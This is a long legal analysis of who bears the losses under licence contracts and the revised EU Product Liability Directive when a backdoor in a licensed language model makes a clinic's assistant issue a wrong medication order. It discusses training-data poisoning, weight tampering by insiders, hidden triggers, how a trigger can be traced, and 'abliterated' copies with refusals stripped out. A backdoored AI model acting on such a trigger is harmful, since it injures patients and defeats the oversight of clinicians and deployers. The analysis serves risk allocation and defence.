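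The deployer may recover much less than the cap. It must first show that the developer broke a promise or is liable for some other reason. The developer will then argue that most of the loss, including the refunds and any compensation paid to the clinic, is consequential. If the developer wins that argument, the deployer may recover only part of its licence fee.

Both companies exclude consequential damages, "including lost profits", a phrase that causes further disputes. A developer would read it as excluding all lost profits, while a deployer would read it as excluding only consequential ones, which would let it claim profits lost as a direct result of the breach. The licence could avoid this argument by stating that refunds and the cost of replacing the model count as direct losses.

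Timing can also reduce the cap. If the deployer pays its €400,000 in monthly instalments and the backdoor causes harm after two months, the deployer has paid only about €67,000. OpenAI's terms count the twelve months back from "the event giving rise to liability". If that event is the wrong medication order, the cap is about €67,000. But a developer could argue that the event was its first supply of the defective model, when the deployer had paid nothing, and that the cap is therefore zero. A court might well reject that result as absurd, but a buyer can avoid the risk by setting the cap at a fixed sum or a full year's fees, whichever is higher.

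Finally, an exception may apply to the exclusion of indirect losses but not to the cap on liability, or the reverse. Suppose a rogue employee was able to plant the backdoor because OpenAI had not followed the security measures it promised its customers. Under the May 2025 agreement, the deployer could then claim for indirect losses. But the cap has no exception for such a failure, so the deployer could recover no more than a year's fees unless OpenAI had also been grossly negligent.

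### Warranties against malicious code

Some customers get better terms than the standard published ones. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of Google's terms for public-sector customers that includes a warranty covering Google's services and software. A deployer with similar bargaining power might start by asking for a warranty against malicious code, a common clause in software contracts.

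Developers already use such wording to protect themselves. OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* forbid advertisers to transmit viruses, "Trojan horses" or "other harmful code" through its advertising services. The same promise from a developer to its customers would clearly cover malware hidden in a model's files, but it is doubtful whether it would cover a backdoor in the weights.

The developer would argue that weights are numbers, and that nobody wrote an instruction to change medication orders. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which could help the developer because viruses are programs. With hosted access, the developer could add that it transmitted only answers, since the model never left its servers. The deployer would reply that weights determine what a computer does, just as a program does. It could also point out that specialists use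 the word "Trojan" for AI backdoors as well as malicious programs, as IARPA's research programme on AI backdoors did. Both readings are reasonable, so a deployer should not pay for a warranty whose coverage may depend on which one a judge prefers.

A warranty that mentions hidden behaviour in the model avoids this dispute, but its other wording can still exclude backdoors with certain origins. The following table applies four possible versions of the warranty to three origins.

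| What the developer promises | Developer planted the backdoor | Outsider poisoned the training data | Training produced it unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model contains no viruses or other harmful code | Unclear | Unclear | Probably no cover |
| To the supplier's knowledge, the model contains no hidden harmful behaviour | Cover | No cover, unless the developer had found it | No cover, unless the developer had found it |
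| The model contains no harmful behaviour that anyone deliberately introduced | Cover | Cover | No cover |
| The model contains no hidden harmful behaviour, whatever its cause | Cover | Cover | Cover |

The words "to the supplier's knowledge" matter most. A developer that never noticed 250 poisoned documents among billions has kept a promise limited to its knowledge. The promise also adds little protection against a developer that did know, because the deployer might have a claim for concealment anyway. A deployer can improve the clause by defining knowledge to include what the developer would have found through specified tests, or by listing the people whose knowledge counts.

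A developer has good reason to refuse the last version in the table, since no known test can rule out a backdoor. A developer that signed it would in effect be insuring its customers, and would want a higher fee. It might agree more readily if the warranty covered only behaviour that causes serious harm during ordinary use.

The parties could also settle for a warranty about the developer's work, for example that it filtered its training data, ran named scanners on the version it supplied and investigated every alarm. The developer can keep this promise, and the deployer can check it against records. But if the developer keeps it and the scanners miss the backdoor, the deployer has no claim under the warranty. None of these warranties would normally cover a copy that someone altered after the developer supplied it, so a deployer that downloads weights from a third party needs a warranty from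 that party.

### Incident reports, testing and higher caps

A duty to disclose incidents would let the deployer withdraw its product before more people are harmed. Under the agreement attached to its healthcare addendum of November 2024, OpenAI must promptly report security incidents it becomes aware of. The agreement takes its definition of a security incident from US health privacy rules, which mainly concern unauthorised access to information systems and interference with them. That definition would probably cover an intruder's alteration of the weights. It fits a poisoned web page poorly, because the developer collected the page itself, and it does not cover behaviour that arose by accident.

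For backdoors, the deployer would do better to require notice whenever the developer has reason to suspect hidden harmful behaviour in a model the deployer uses. The clause should also cover related models, since the same poisoned documents may have gone into several versions. The developer's silence would then itself be a breach of contract, so the deployer would not have to prove an intention to deceive or persuade an English court that the developer had a duty to speak.

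OpenAI gives customers its latest independent audit reports on request, up to once a year. These reports evaluate security policies, procedures and controls, so they may show that few employees can alter the weights, but not what the weights make the model do. A deployer negotiating audit rights could ask for the results of backdoor scans and a summary of where the training data came from. If the developer will not release the weights, the parties could let an independent specialist scan them on the developer's premises.

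A deployer should also get written permission to run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit reverse engineering, and OpenAI also prohibits bypassing its safety measures. Sending thousands of strange prompts to look for a trigger is probably not reverse engineering, but a developer could disagree. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the exclusion of indirect losses no longer protects a customer that breaks these restrictions from OpenAI's claims.

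Developers sometimes accept higher caps. OpenAI's healthcare addendum limits the company's liability under it to the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments. For the deployer in the clinic case, three times the annual payments would be €1.2 million. But the addendum mainly covers the protection of health information, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility in it for any diagnosis or course of treatment, so the higher cap would probably not apply to a wrong medication order.

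A buyer that asks for a higher cap for "security failures" should check that the term covers tampering with training data and weights. Even then, a higher cap achieves little unless a backdoor would breach a promise in the licence and the losses the buyer wants to recover are not excluded as consequential. A buyer that uses all its bargaining power on the cap could be entitled to recover €1.2 million for a breach but be unable to prove one.

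### The clinic case

The clinic lost €900,000 and the deployer lost €1.5 million, a total of €2.4 million in business losses. Even if the deployer has paid a full year's fees, the developer has broken a valid warranty, and the contract does not exclude any of the losses as consequential, a cap of one year's fees limits the deployer's recovery to €400,000, or one sixth of the total.

The rest depends on the deployer's contract with the clinic. If the deployer's liability to the clinic is unlimited, it pays the clinic €900,000 and bears €2 million after the developer's payment. The deployer could instead have capped its liability. The table shows how the €2.4 million would be divided with and without such a cap, assuming that the clinic pays €50,000 a year for the assistant and that the cap is one year's fees.

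| Contract terms | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Clinic bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid licence capped at one year's fees, no cap for the clinic's claim | €400,000 | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| Paid licence capped at one year's fees, clinic's claim capped at €50,000 | €400,000 | €1,150,000 | €850,000 |
| Paid licence capped at three years' fees, no cap for the clinic's claim | €1,200,000 | €1,200,000 | €0 |
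| Free open-weight model, no cap for the clinic's claim | €0 | €2,400,000 | €0 |
| Free open-weight model, clinic's claim capped at €50,000 | €0 | €1,550,000 | €850,000 |

The deployer's liability cap leaves the clinic to bear €850,000 of the loss, although the clinic had the least chance of finding the backdoor. Deployers have a reason to cap their liability when they cannot recover the money from the developer. JPMorgan's terms for its AI agent reportedly leave losses with the client in a similar way.

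The paid licence gives little financial protection compared with the free model. Under a one-year cap, a paying deployer could recover at most €400,000, the same amount that a deployer using free weights saves in licence fees over a year. The paid model may be better or better tested, and using free weights has its own costs, but expecting the developer to cover a large loss is not a good reason to choose the paid licence.

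The patient's €600,000 claim is different because the patient did not agree to either cap. If the deployer has to pay it, the same €400,000 limit still applies to the deployer's total recovery from the developer, so a deployer with no cap on the clinic's claim would bear €2.6 million of the €3 million total. If the patient sues the developer instead, the developer may try to recover the money from the deployer under the customer's indemnity. Meta's licence wording would give the developer a particularly strong basis for this, even though the deployer had paid nothing for the model.

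## EU product liability: which companies pay and for which losses

The patient in the clinic case has no contract with the developer or the deployer, so the main claim in the EU is likely to be under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective products. The patient has to prove only that the product was less safe than people have a right to expect and that this caused the injury.

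The Directive is now the EU's main liability law for AI, because the EU formally withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). It protects people rather than businesses, so it covers the patient's €600,000 but none of the other €2.4 million.

### Software and hosted models as products

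Article 4(1) of the Directive includes software in the definition of a product. This avoids most of the argument that arises in contract law, where a deployer's claim can fail because a court decides that a model is not goods, or that hosted access is a service. Recital 13 adds that software counts however it is supplied, whether on a device, in the cloud or by subscription, and that companies that provide AI systems are treated as manufacturers. Recitals explain a directive and help courts interpret its articles, but they do not create rules of their own.

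A developer could still argue that weights are only a file of numbers, and therefore information, which is not a product under recital 13. The recital's examples of information are the content of e-books and "mere source code". The argument is weak because the recital covers software on the ground that it can cause damage when a computer runs it, as happened in the clinic case. An e-book can cause damage only if somebody acts on what it says.

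Arguing that the Directive mentions AI systems but not foundation models would probably not help the developer either. Article 4(4) defines a component as any tangible or intangible item that forms part of a product or connects to it, and the maker of a defective component can be liable to the patient.

Hosted access also qualifies as a "related service", which is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The Directive covers these services, though not services in general. Recital 17 gives live traffic data for a navigation system as an example. The medication-ordering assistant cannot write an order without the developer's model, so the hosted model fits the definition at least as well as the traffic data does. A developer that hosts its model may be in a better position than a seller under contract law, but it gains little under the Directive.

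### Free and open-source models

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion most clearly covers a volunteer who uploads an altered model to Hugging Face without payment. It is harder to determine whether it covers a company that releases its weights free of charge.

Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity under Article 4(7), and recital 26 mentions products given away in a sponsoring campaign. A patient could argue that a developer releases free weights to attract customers to its paid services. The developer would rely on recital 14, under which placing open-source software in a public repository does not normally count as putting it on the market. The recital's examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's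 security or compatibility. The patient has the better argument if the developer also sells hosted access to the same model, but the text does not settle the point.

There is also some doubt about which models count as open source. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. The MIT licence grants those freedoms, but a developer that releases only the weights withholds the training data and often the training code. A licence that restricts who may use the model, or for what purpose, fits the description less well.

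Under recital 15, a deployer that integrates a free model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, but the exclusion still protects the volunteer who wrote it. The MIT licence also excludes any contract claim against the volunteer, so the deployer would probably have to bear the patient's €600,000 alone.

### The possible defendants

The deployer is the most obvious defendant because it makes the finished product. Under Article 8(1), it is also liable for defects in any component it integrated or allowed someone else to integrate. This includes the backdoor, even if the deployer had only hosted access to the model and could not have found it.

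A company can also become a manufacturer by putting its own name on a product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this point for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. If a supplier of clinic software bought the assistant from the deployer and sold it under its own name, the patient could sue that supplier too. Article 4(10) also covers a company that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that built its own assistant on a licensed model could be liable to its patients as a manufacturer. A clinic that only buys the assistant is not a manufacturer, but it may be liable under national medical law.

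The developer is liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective, the defect made the assistant defective, and the deployer controlled the integration. The deployer did control it, because it connected the model itself. If the deployer's product instead let clinics plug in a model of their choice, the deployer would have a good argument that it was not responsible for that model, because under recital 18 making a connection technically possible does not amount to consent.

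If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to perform certain tasks on the developer's behalf. A model's importer may be difficult to identify, because the importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, and a US developer that licenses its model online to a European deployer arguably does this itself. A European subsidiary that signs the licence is a more likely importer. If there is no importer or representative, liability passes to a "fulfilment service provider", but the definition requires at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, which does not fit a download well.

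| Company | When it is liable to the patient | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer, as maker of the assistant | The assistant is defective, including because of the model inside it | Article 8(1)(a) |
| Developer, as maker of a component | Its model is defective and made the assistant defective | Article 8(1)(b) |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer it imports from or represents is outside the EU | Article 8(1)(c) |
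| Company that substantially modifies a product | It makes the change outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies the result commercially or puts it into service | Article 8(2) |
| Distributor | The patient cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | Article 8(3) |

Denmark proposes to be stricter with distributors by keeping a rule that requires them to prove they did not make the product dangerous, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national legislation. The firm expects disputes over whether the Directive permits this, because Article 3 generally forbids countries from giving victims more or less protection than the Directive does.

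### When fine-tuning makes a deployer a manufacturer

A deployer that sells an assistant is the assistant's manufacturer, whether or not it fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning can also make it the model's manufacturer. The second role matters most to companies that adapt a model and pass it on without building a product around it, but it may also affect how the developer and the deployer share the loss.

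Under Article 4(18), a court first checks whether EU or national safety rules define a substantial modification for that kind of product, as they may for medical software. If they do not, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the level of risk.

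Suppose the deployer trains the model on past orders so that it can process the clinics' abbreviations. This change is probably not substantial, because a developer that offers fine-tuning would expect it and it adds little danger. If the deployer instead turns a general writing model into one that calculates doses, the purpose changes and the risk increases. The outcome depends on whether the developer's risk assessment covered medical use, and the deployer has probably never seen that assessment. A developer whose terms forbid clinical use would say that it did not plan for it, but the deployer could answer that the ban shows the developer had considered that use.

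The modification must also take place outside the original manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) defines control to include modifications that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers seems to authorise the modification. If so, the deployer does not become the model's manufacturer, and the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that the backdoor arose during fine-tuning. This is harsh on the developer if the backdoor came from the deployer's training data, although the developer could still seek recourse from the deployer.

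The same definition causes a problem for open-weight models, because their licences expressly allow modification. If a general permission counts as consent, a commercial developer would remain in control of every altered copy, including one in which a stranger had planted a backdoor. A court could avoid this by requiring consent to the specific modification. The developer could cite recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an integration merely by failing to prohibit it. But express permission goes further than that. No court has decided the question, since the Directive does not apply until 9 December 2026.

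Someone who plants a backdoor in a finished model creates a new hazard, so the change would almost certainly be substantial. Removing a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, as the makers of "abliterated" copies do, would probably be substantial too. But a person who makes such a change becomes a manufacturer only if they then supply the model or put it into service commercially, which again excludes the volunteers who upload most abliterated copies.

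A company that made a substantial modification can avoid liability as a modifier under Article 11(1)(g) by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. The exemption suits a refurbished machine whose brakes fail after its battery is replaced, but it is difficult to apply to a model because fine-tuning can change weights throughout it. The company's best evidence would be a test showing that the same trigger produces the same wrong order in the original version, which would mean the backdoor existed before the fine-tuning. Even then, the exemption would not protect the deployer in the clinic case from the patient's claim, because the patient could still sue it as the maker of the assistant.

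### Who can claim, and for which losses

Article 5 provides compensation only for harm to natural persons, meaning humans rather than companies. But a person or body that has taken over the victim's rights can also claim. A health insurer that paid for the patient's treatment could therefore recover the cost if national law or its contract transferred the patient's claim to it. Heirs can claim if the patient dies, and national law may let relatives claim for losses the patient's injury causes them.

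A backdoor in a widely used model could injure many people, and the Directive lets someone sue on their behalf. National procedures differ. For example, a representative action requires at least 50 consumers with similar cases in Austria and at least 10 in the Czech Republic, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, which covers twelve countries in central and south-eastern Europe.

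Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Under recital 21, a doctor must certify the condition, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Anxiety after learning of a wrong prescription would not normally qualify. A patient who is physically injured can recover medical costs, lost income and, if national law provides for it, compensation for pain and suffering.

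The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the Directive covers property damage "of any amount", and several countries are abolishing a €500 deduction that their old laws required. But a claimant cannot recover for damage to the defective product itself, damage that a defective component does to the product containing it, or damage to property used only for work.

The Directive allows claims for damaged property unless it was used exclusively for professional purposes, but recital 22 excludes data with any professional use. Suppose a defective program overheats and ruins a laptop that a self-employed nurse uses for both work and family photographs. The nurse can claim for the laptop and the lost photographs, but not for a digital diary containing both work appointments and family birthdays. Even for private data, there may be no loss to compensate if the owner can restore a backup at no cost.

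The distinction between people and businesses largely explains these limits, but according to recital 22, the legislators also wanted the data rule to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. Their concern is reasonable, since one faulty update can corrupt files at thousands of companies. However, the rule also excludes some of the largest losses from a backdoor.

Even consumers cannot claim for pure economic loss. If a backdoor made a personal AI agent send its owner's savings to a criminal, the owner could not recover the money under the Directive. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase has already warned customers that they will bear such losses. A privacy breach alone is not grounds for a claim either, so claims over patient records leaked through a backdoor would fall under data protection law instead.

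These exclusions do not prevent claims under contract law or national rules on negligence, which Article 2(4) leaves in place. The clinic and the deployer have to rely on those laws.

### Joint liability to the victim

If the deployer and the developer are both liable, Article 12(1) makes them jointly and severally liable. The patient can demand the full €600,000 from either without having to work out how much each contributed. This is especially useful if the deployer cannot survive the loss of its main product, because the patient could then collect everything from the developer, which would bear the risk of the deployer's bankruptcy.

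Under Article 13, a third party's act does not reduce either company's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The developer still owes the full amount if an outsider poisoned its training data, and the deployer still owes it if a careful nurse would have noticed the wrong order. A court can reduce the compensation only if the patient, or someone for whom the patient is responsible, was at fault.

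Article 15 prevents a company from limiting or excluding its liability to the victim by contract. An "as is" clause, a cap of one year's fees or a disclaimer the patient accepted when registering at the clinic would therefore not affect the claim. Under recital 56, national law cannot cap liability either.

### Recourse between the companies

A company that has paid the patient can seek recourse from the others under Article 14. The Directive leaves each company's share to national law, and the licence may then limit how much can be recovered. Article 15 protects only the injured person, so a developer can argue that its liability cap still applies when the deployer seeks recourse.

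The one express rule on waiving recourse, Article 12(2), allows a company that builds software into its product to agree not to seek recourse from the software's maker if the maker was a microenterprise or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. Under the EU definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Linked and partner companies count towards these limits, so a large developer cannot qualify by supplying its model through a small subsidiary. The waiver might apply to a start-up that fine-tunes a medical model, but not to the developer of a leading foundation model.

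This rule leaves unclear whether larger developers can also exclude or cap recourse. A deployer could argue that they cannot, because the Directive would not need a special permission for small companies if everyone could already contract out of recourse. The developer would reply that Article 14 leaves recourse to national law, which generally lets businesses divide losses as they wish. The developer's reading fits the wording of Article 15 better, but it makes Article 12(2) largely redundant. Until a court decides, a deployer cannot safely assume that the Directive overrides the cap in its licence.

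The next table shows how much of the patient's €600,000 loss each company could ultimately bear. Except where noted, the patient sues the deployer, and national law would make the developer bear the whole loss if the contract did not provide otherwise.

| Situation | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|
| The licence does not limit recourse | €600,000 | €0 |
| A valid cap of one year's fees applies | €400,000 | €200,000 |
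| The licence validly excludes this kind of claim | €0 | €600,000 |
| The developer is a small enterprise and the deployer waived recourse | €0 | €600,000 |
| The patient sues the developer, which enforces a valid indemnity against the deployer | €0 | €600,000 |
| A volunteer supplied the model outside any commercial activity | €0 | €600,000 |

The Directive thus gives the patient two defendants in most commercial cases, but the company with the best access to the model may not bear the loss. A developer with strong bargaining power can shift much of the cost back to the deployer if the deployer is solvent.

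### Model versions released earlier

The Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left products from that day covered by neither directive, because the 1985 directive continues to apply only to earlier products. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date on 7 May.

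The applicable law depends on when the product was first supplied, not when the injury occurred. If a company first supplied a product in November 2026 and it injures a patient in 2028, the old 1985 directive governs the claim. This disadvantages the patient because that directive does not mention software, and the legislators acknowledged uncertainty about what counted as a product under it.

The Directive defines placing a product on the market as first supplying it in the EU, but it is not obvious when that happens for a model. For machines, EU product rules normally apply to each individual machine, so a new unit of an old design is a new product. If courts treat each downloaded copy of a model the same way, the new law covers weights that a deployer first downloads in January 2027, even if the developer released that version a year earlier. If they treat the version as the product, the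 old law applies. Hosted access fits neither approach well, because the customer never receives a copy.

The assistant is a separate product with its own release date. Suppose the developer released its model in October 2026 and the deployer began selling the assistant in February 2027. The patient has a claim under the new law against the deployer, which is liable for defective components as well as its own work. The developer could argue that the old law applies to its component. The patient might then have to sue the two companies under different laws, and the claim against the developer would be less certain.

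Under recital 40 of the Directive, an update or an AI system's continued learning brings an older product under the new law only if it substantially modifies the product. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns more broadly that any "substantial modification or update" may do so. Under the recital's test, a small security fix in 2027 would leave an older assistant under the old law, but replacing its foundation model with a new version could well bring it under the new law, especially if the new version introduced a backdoor. Developers regularly retire old models, so most hosted products will probably come under the new law within a few years. Weights stored on a clinic's own computers could stay under the old law for much longer.

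### National laws before the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, a process called transposition. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to complete it, and many will miss the deadline. Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Bundestag had passed the law in October and that the new rules apply from 9 December.

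The table combines these reports with Wolf Theiss's information from late November and Reed Smith's survey from late summer. An asterisk marks countries whose status is from late summer, some of which may have acted since.

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
| Bill in parliament | Czech Republic, Netherlands* |
| Draft published, no law passed | Austria, Belgium*, Bulgaria, Cyprus*, Denmark*, Finland*, Italy*, Poland, Romania, Slovenia*, Sweden* |
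| First steps, no published draft | Estonia*, France*, Ireland*, Latvia* |
| No known public progress | Greece*, Luxembourg*, Malta*, Portugal*, Spain* |

Northern Ireland must also implement the Directive by 9 December, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK keeps its own product liability law.

A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so if France misses the deadline for transposing the Directive into national law, a French patient would have to sue the deployer under the existing French rules. French courts must interpret those rules in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite them. In some circumstances, the patient could instead claim compensation from the state for its delay.

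National laws passed after the deadline may also differ in how they treat products first sold in the meantime. Wolf Theiss reports that Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products placed on the market after 8 December. Poland's draft would keep the old rules for anything placed on the market before the new law takes effect. If Poland passed it three months late without changing that provision, assistants first sold during those months would remain under the old rules, contrary to the Directive. A developer that releases the same model version across the EU could therefore face different rules in different countries.

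### The clinic case

The figures below assume that the new law applies, that the patient proves the defect and that no defence succeeds.

| Loss | Amount | Covered by the Directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury | €600,000 | Yes | It is a personal injury to a natural person |
| Clinic's corrupted records | €900,000 | No | The clinic is a business and the data are professional |
| Deployer's shutdown and refunds | €1,500,000 | No | It is a company's pure economic loss |

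The exclusion would still apply if the clinic belonged to one doctor rather than a company, because the records would be professional data even though the doctor is a natural person. The deployer has an even weaker claim, since it is a company, its loss is purely economic, and the product it can no longer sell is the defective one.

The developer and the deployer must together pay the patient's €600,000. If the deployer pays first, its recourse claim alone can use up a €400,000 cap, leaving nothing for its other losses.

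## EU product liability: proving the defect and the available defences

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. That can be difficult with a backdoor, because the failure may be impossible to repeat and most of the evidence is on the developer's servers.

The Directive helps the patient through court-ordered disclosure and through presumptions, which let a court infer a fact unless the defendant disproves it. The companies have several defences, the most contested of which is the development risk defence.

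### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court looks at what the public at large may expect, so it does not matter what this patient knew about language models. It also considers how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and whom it was intended for. Recital 30 adds that life-sustaining medical devices justify particularly high expectations, and a tool that orders medication is close to that category.

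A backdoor that changes prescriptions fails this test, because nobody expects an irrelevant word to change a patient's medicine. A warning that AI can make mistakes would not prevent liability, since under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The developer also could not escape liability by arguing that nobody programmed the behaviour, because under recital 32 a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

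Ordinary errors are a harder case. If the assistant made one random mistake in 10,000 orders and clinicians made mistakes more often, a company could argue that the public is not entitled to expect better. The Directive sets no acceptable error rate.

The patient does not have to prove that a backdoor existed. An unsafe assistant is enough for the claim against the deployer, whatever the cause, but the claim against the developer requires a defect in the model.

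When assessing defectiveness, the court must also consider any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and recital 32 confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective. A backdoor is a vulnerability if someone who knows the trigger can use it to cause harm.

The deployer's decision to shut down the assistant is relevant evidence, but under recital 34 it does not create a presumption that the product was defective. A later, safer version does not by itself prove a defect either.

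Later claimants may have an easier task because a court can find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The EU's Court of Justice set out this rule in a 2015 judgment on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. It suits AI models well because every unaltered copy of a version has the same weights. Once one patient has proved that a version contains the backdoor, the next would mainly have to prove that the backdoor caused their injury.

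### Court-ordered disclosure

The patient may start with only medical records and a copy of the order. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to make a defendant disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court can also require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

The patient should ask for the exact text the assistant sent to the model, the model's answer, the version that produced it and any similar complaints. The developer may also have scan results and training records. Under recital 42, disclosure can include new documents that compile or classify existing evidence. A developer could refuse to run a new backdoor scan, arguing that this would create evidence rather than compile it. The Directive does not settle this point, but a court might appoint an expert under national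 rules to run the scan.

These disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. If the patient sues only a deployer with hosted access, that defendant does not have the weights and training records at its disposal, and whether the court can demand them from the developer depends on national law. The patient therefore has a strong reason to sue both the deployer and the developer.

The weights are probably a trade secret, but that alone does not justify withholding them. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to documents to a few people or allow redacted copies. A developer would argue that releasing such an expensive model is disproportionate in a €600,000 case. An independent expert could instead test the model on the developer's premises and give the patient the result without a copy of the weights.

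According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that the Directive requires more disclosure than Belgium's existing rules. The firm also warns that many EU countries do not protect in-house lawyers' communications, so a company lawyer's memo about a suspected backdoor could become evidence.

Developers retire old versions of hosted models, and a company cannot disclose a version it has deleted. The patient's lawyer should therefore ask early for an order to preserve the model version and the logs, if national procedure allows one.

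### Presumptions of defect and causation

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer facing a single €600,000 claim might accept this presumption rather than let outsiders inspect its model's weights. That would be riskier if hundreds of patients had similar claims.

The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage the patient suffered. Under Recital 46, such breaches include failing to equip a product with legally required logging. This could help a patient who cannot reconstruct the order because the assistant kept no record.

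A third presumption applies when an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recital's example is an exploding glass bottle. An order for a hundred times the normal dose might qualify, and the patient would not need to explain what caused the error. If the assistant ordered a plausible drug that was wrong for this patient, the companies could reasonably deny that the malfunction was obvious.

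Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Under Recital 47, the court judges typicality mainly from similar cases. There are no known cases of backdoors injuring patients, but wrong doses have injured many, so the patient should describe the defect as the assistant's ordering of wrong doses.

Finally, under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect, causation or both if, despite any disclosure, the patient would face excessive difficulties in proving them and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulties and says that the patient need not explain how the AI system works. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows that.

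The companies can rebut every presumption, but neither a clean scan nor a long record of correct orders would be strong evidence against a suspected backdoor.

### When nobody knows the trigger

The patient can win without identifying the trigger or reproducing the failure, but needs evidence that the clinic entered the right order, that the assistant placed a different one, and that the difference caused the injury. The original entry is especially important because a staff member's typing error is the most obvious explanation that would clear both companies.

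To succeed against the developer, the claimant also needs evidence that the error came from the model. If the log shows that the model received a correct request and returned the wrong drug, the deployer's software probably did not cause the error. If the deployer's software sent the model the wrong patient's record, the model may have worked correctly.

A trigger is usually easier to find after an accident than before, because it was probably somewhere in the one order that went wrong. An expert who has the log can rerun that order and remove words until the error disappears, instead of searching every possible combination of words. If the assistant normally makes one mistake in 1,000 orders but produces the wrong drug in 18 of 20 repeats of this order, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The expert needs the same model version and the same conditions, including the date if the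 trigger might depend on it.

If the version no longer exists, the patient has to rely on evidence of similar errors at other clinics or on an expert who can rule out other causes. The Directive does not define "likely", but under recital 48 it requires less than the high degree of probability that national laws often demand. One unexplained wrong order might be enough against the deployer, which is liable for any defect in the assistant. It would probably not be enough against the developer, because the patient could not show whether the error came from the model or the deployer's software.

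### Security duties under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Proving a breach of a mandatory safety requirement would make the defect much easier for the patient to establish, but the most relevant requirement, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, does not apply yet. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks and, where appropriate, to have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of ready-made components used in training). This duty falls mainly on the company that sells the assistant, which the Act calls the "provider", rather than on the clinic that uses it, the "deployer".

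The assistant would be high-risk if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment, as software that guides treatment decisions often does. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for such systems to 2 August 2028, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives AI embedded in medical devices as an example. The duties for separate high-risk uses, such as recruitment, start on 2 December 2027.

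Many assistants will be exempt even after August 2028. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An assistant first sold in February 2027 might therefore never have to comply with Article 15, though replacing its foundation model would probably end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include assistants for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection.

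Article 15 applies to AI systems, so it does not cover a developer that supplies only a model. But the AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the rule that extends the Act to any company placing such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the 2026 changes did not suspend these duties, which have applied since August 2025.

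The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that presumptively includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55, their developers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model. A developer that let a rogue employee alter the weights unnoticed may have breached the cybersecurity duty. A breach is harder to argue if the backdoor came from a poisoned web page in the training data, because nobody broke into the developer's systems.

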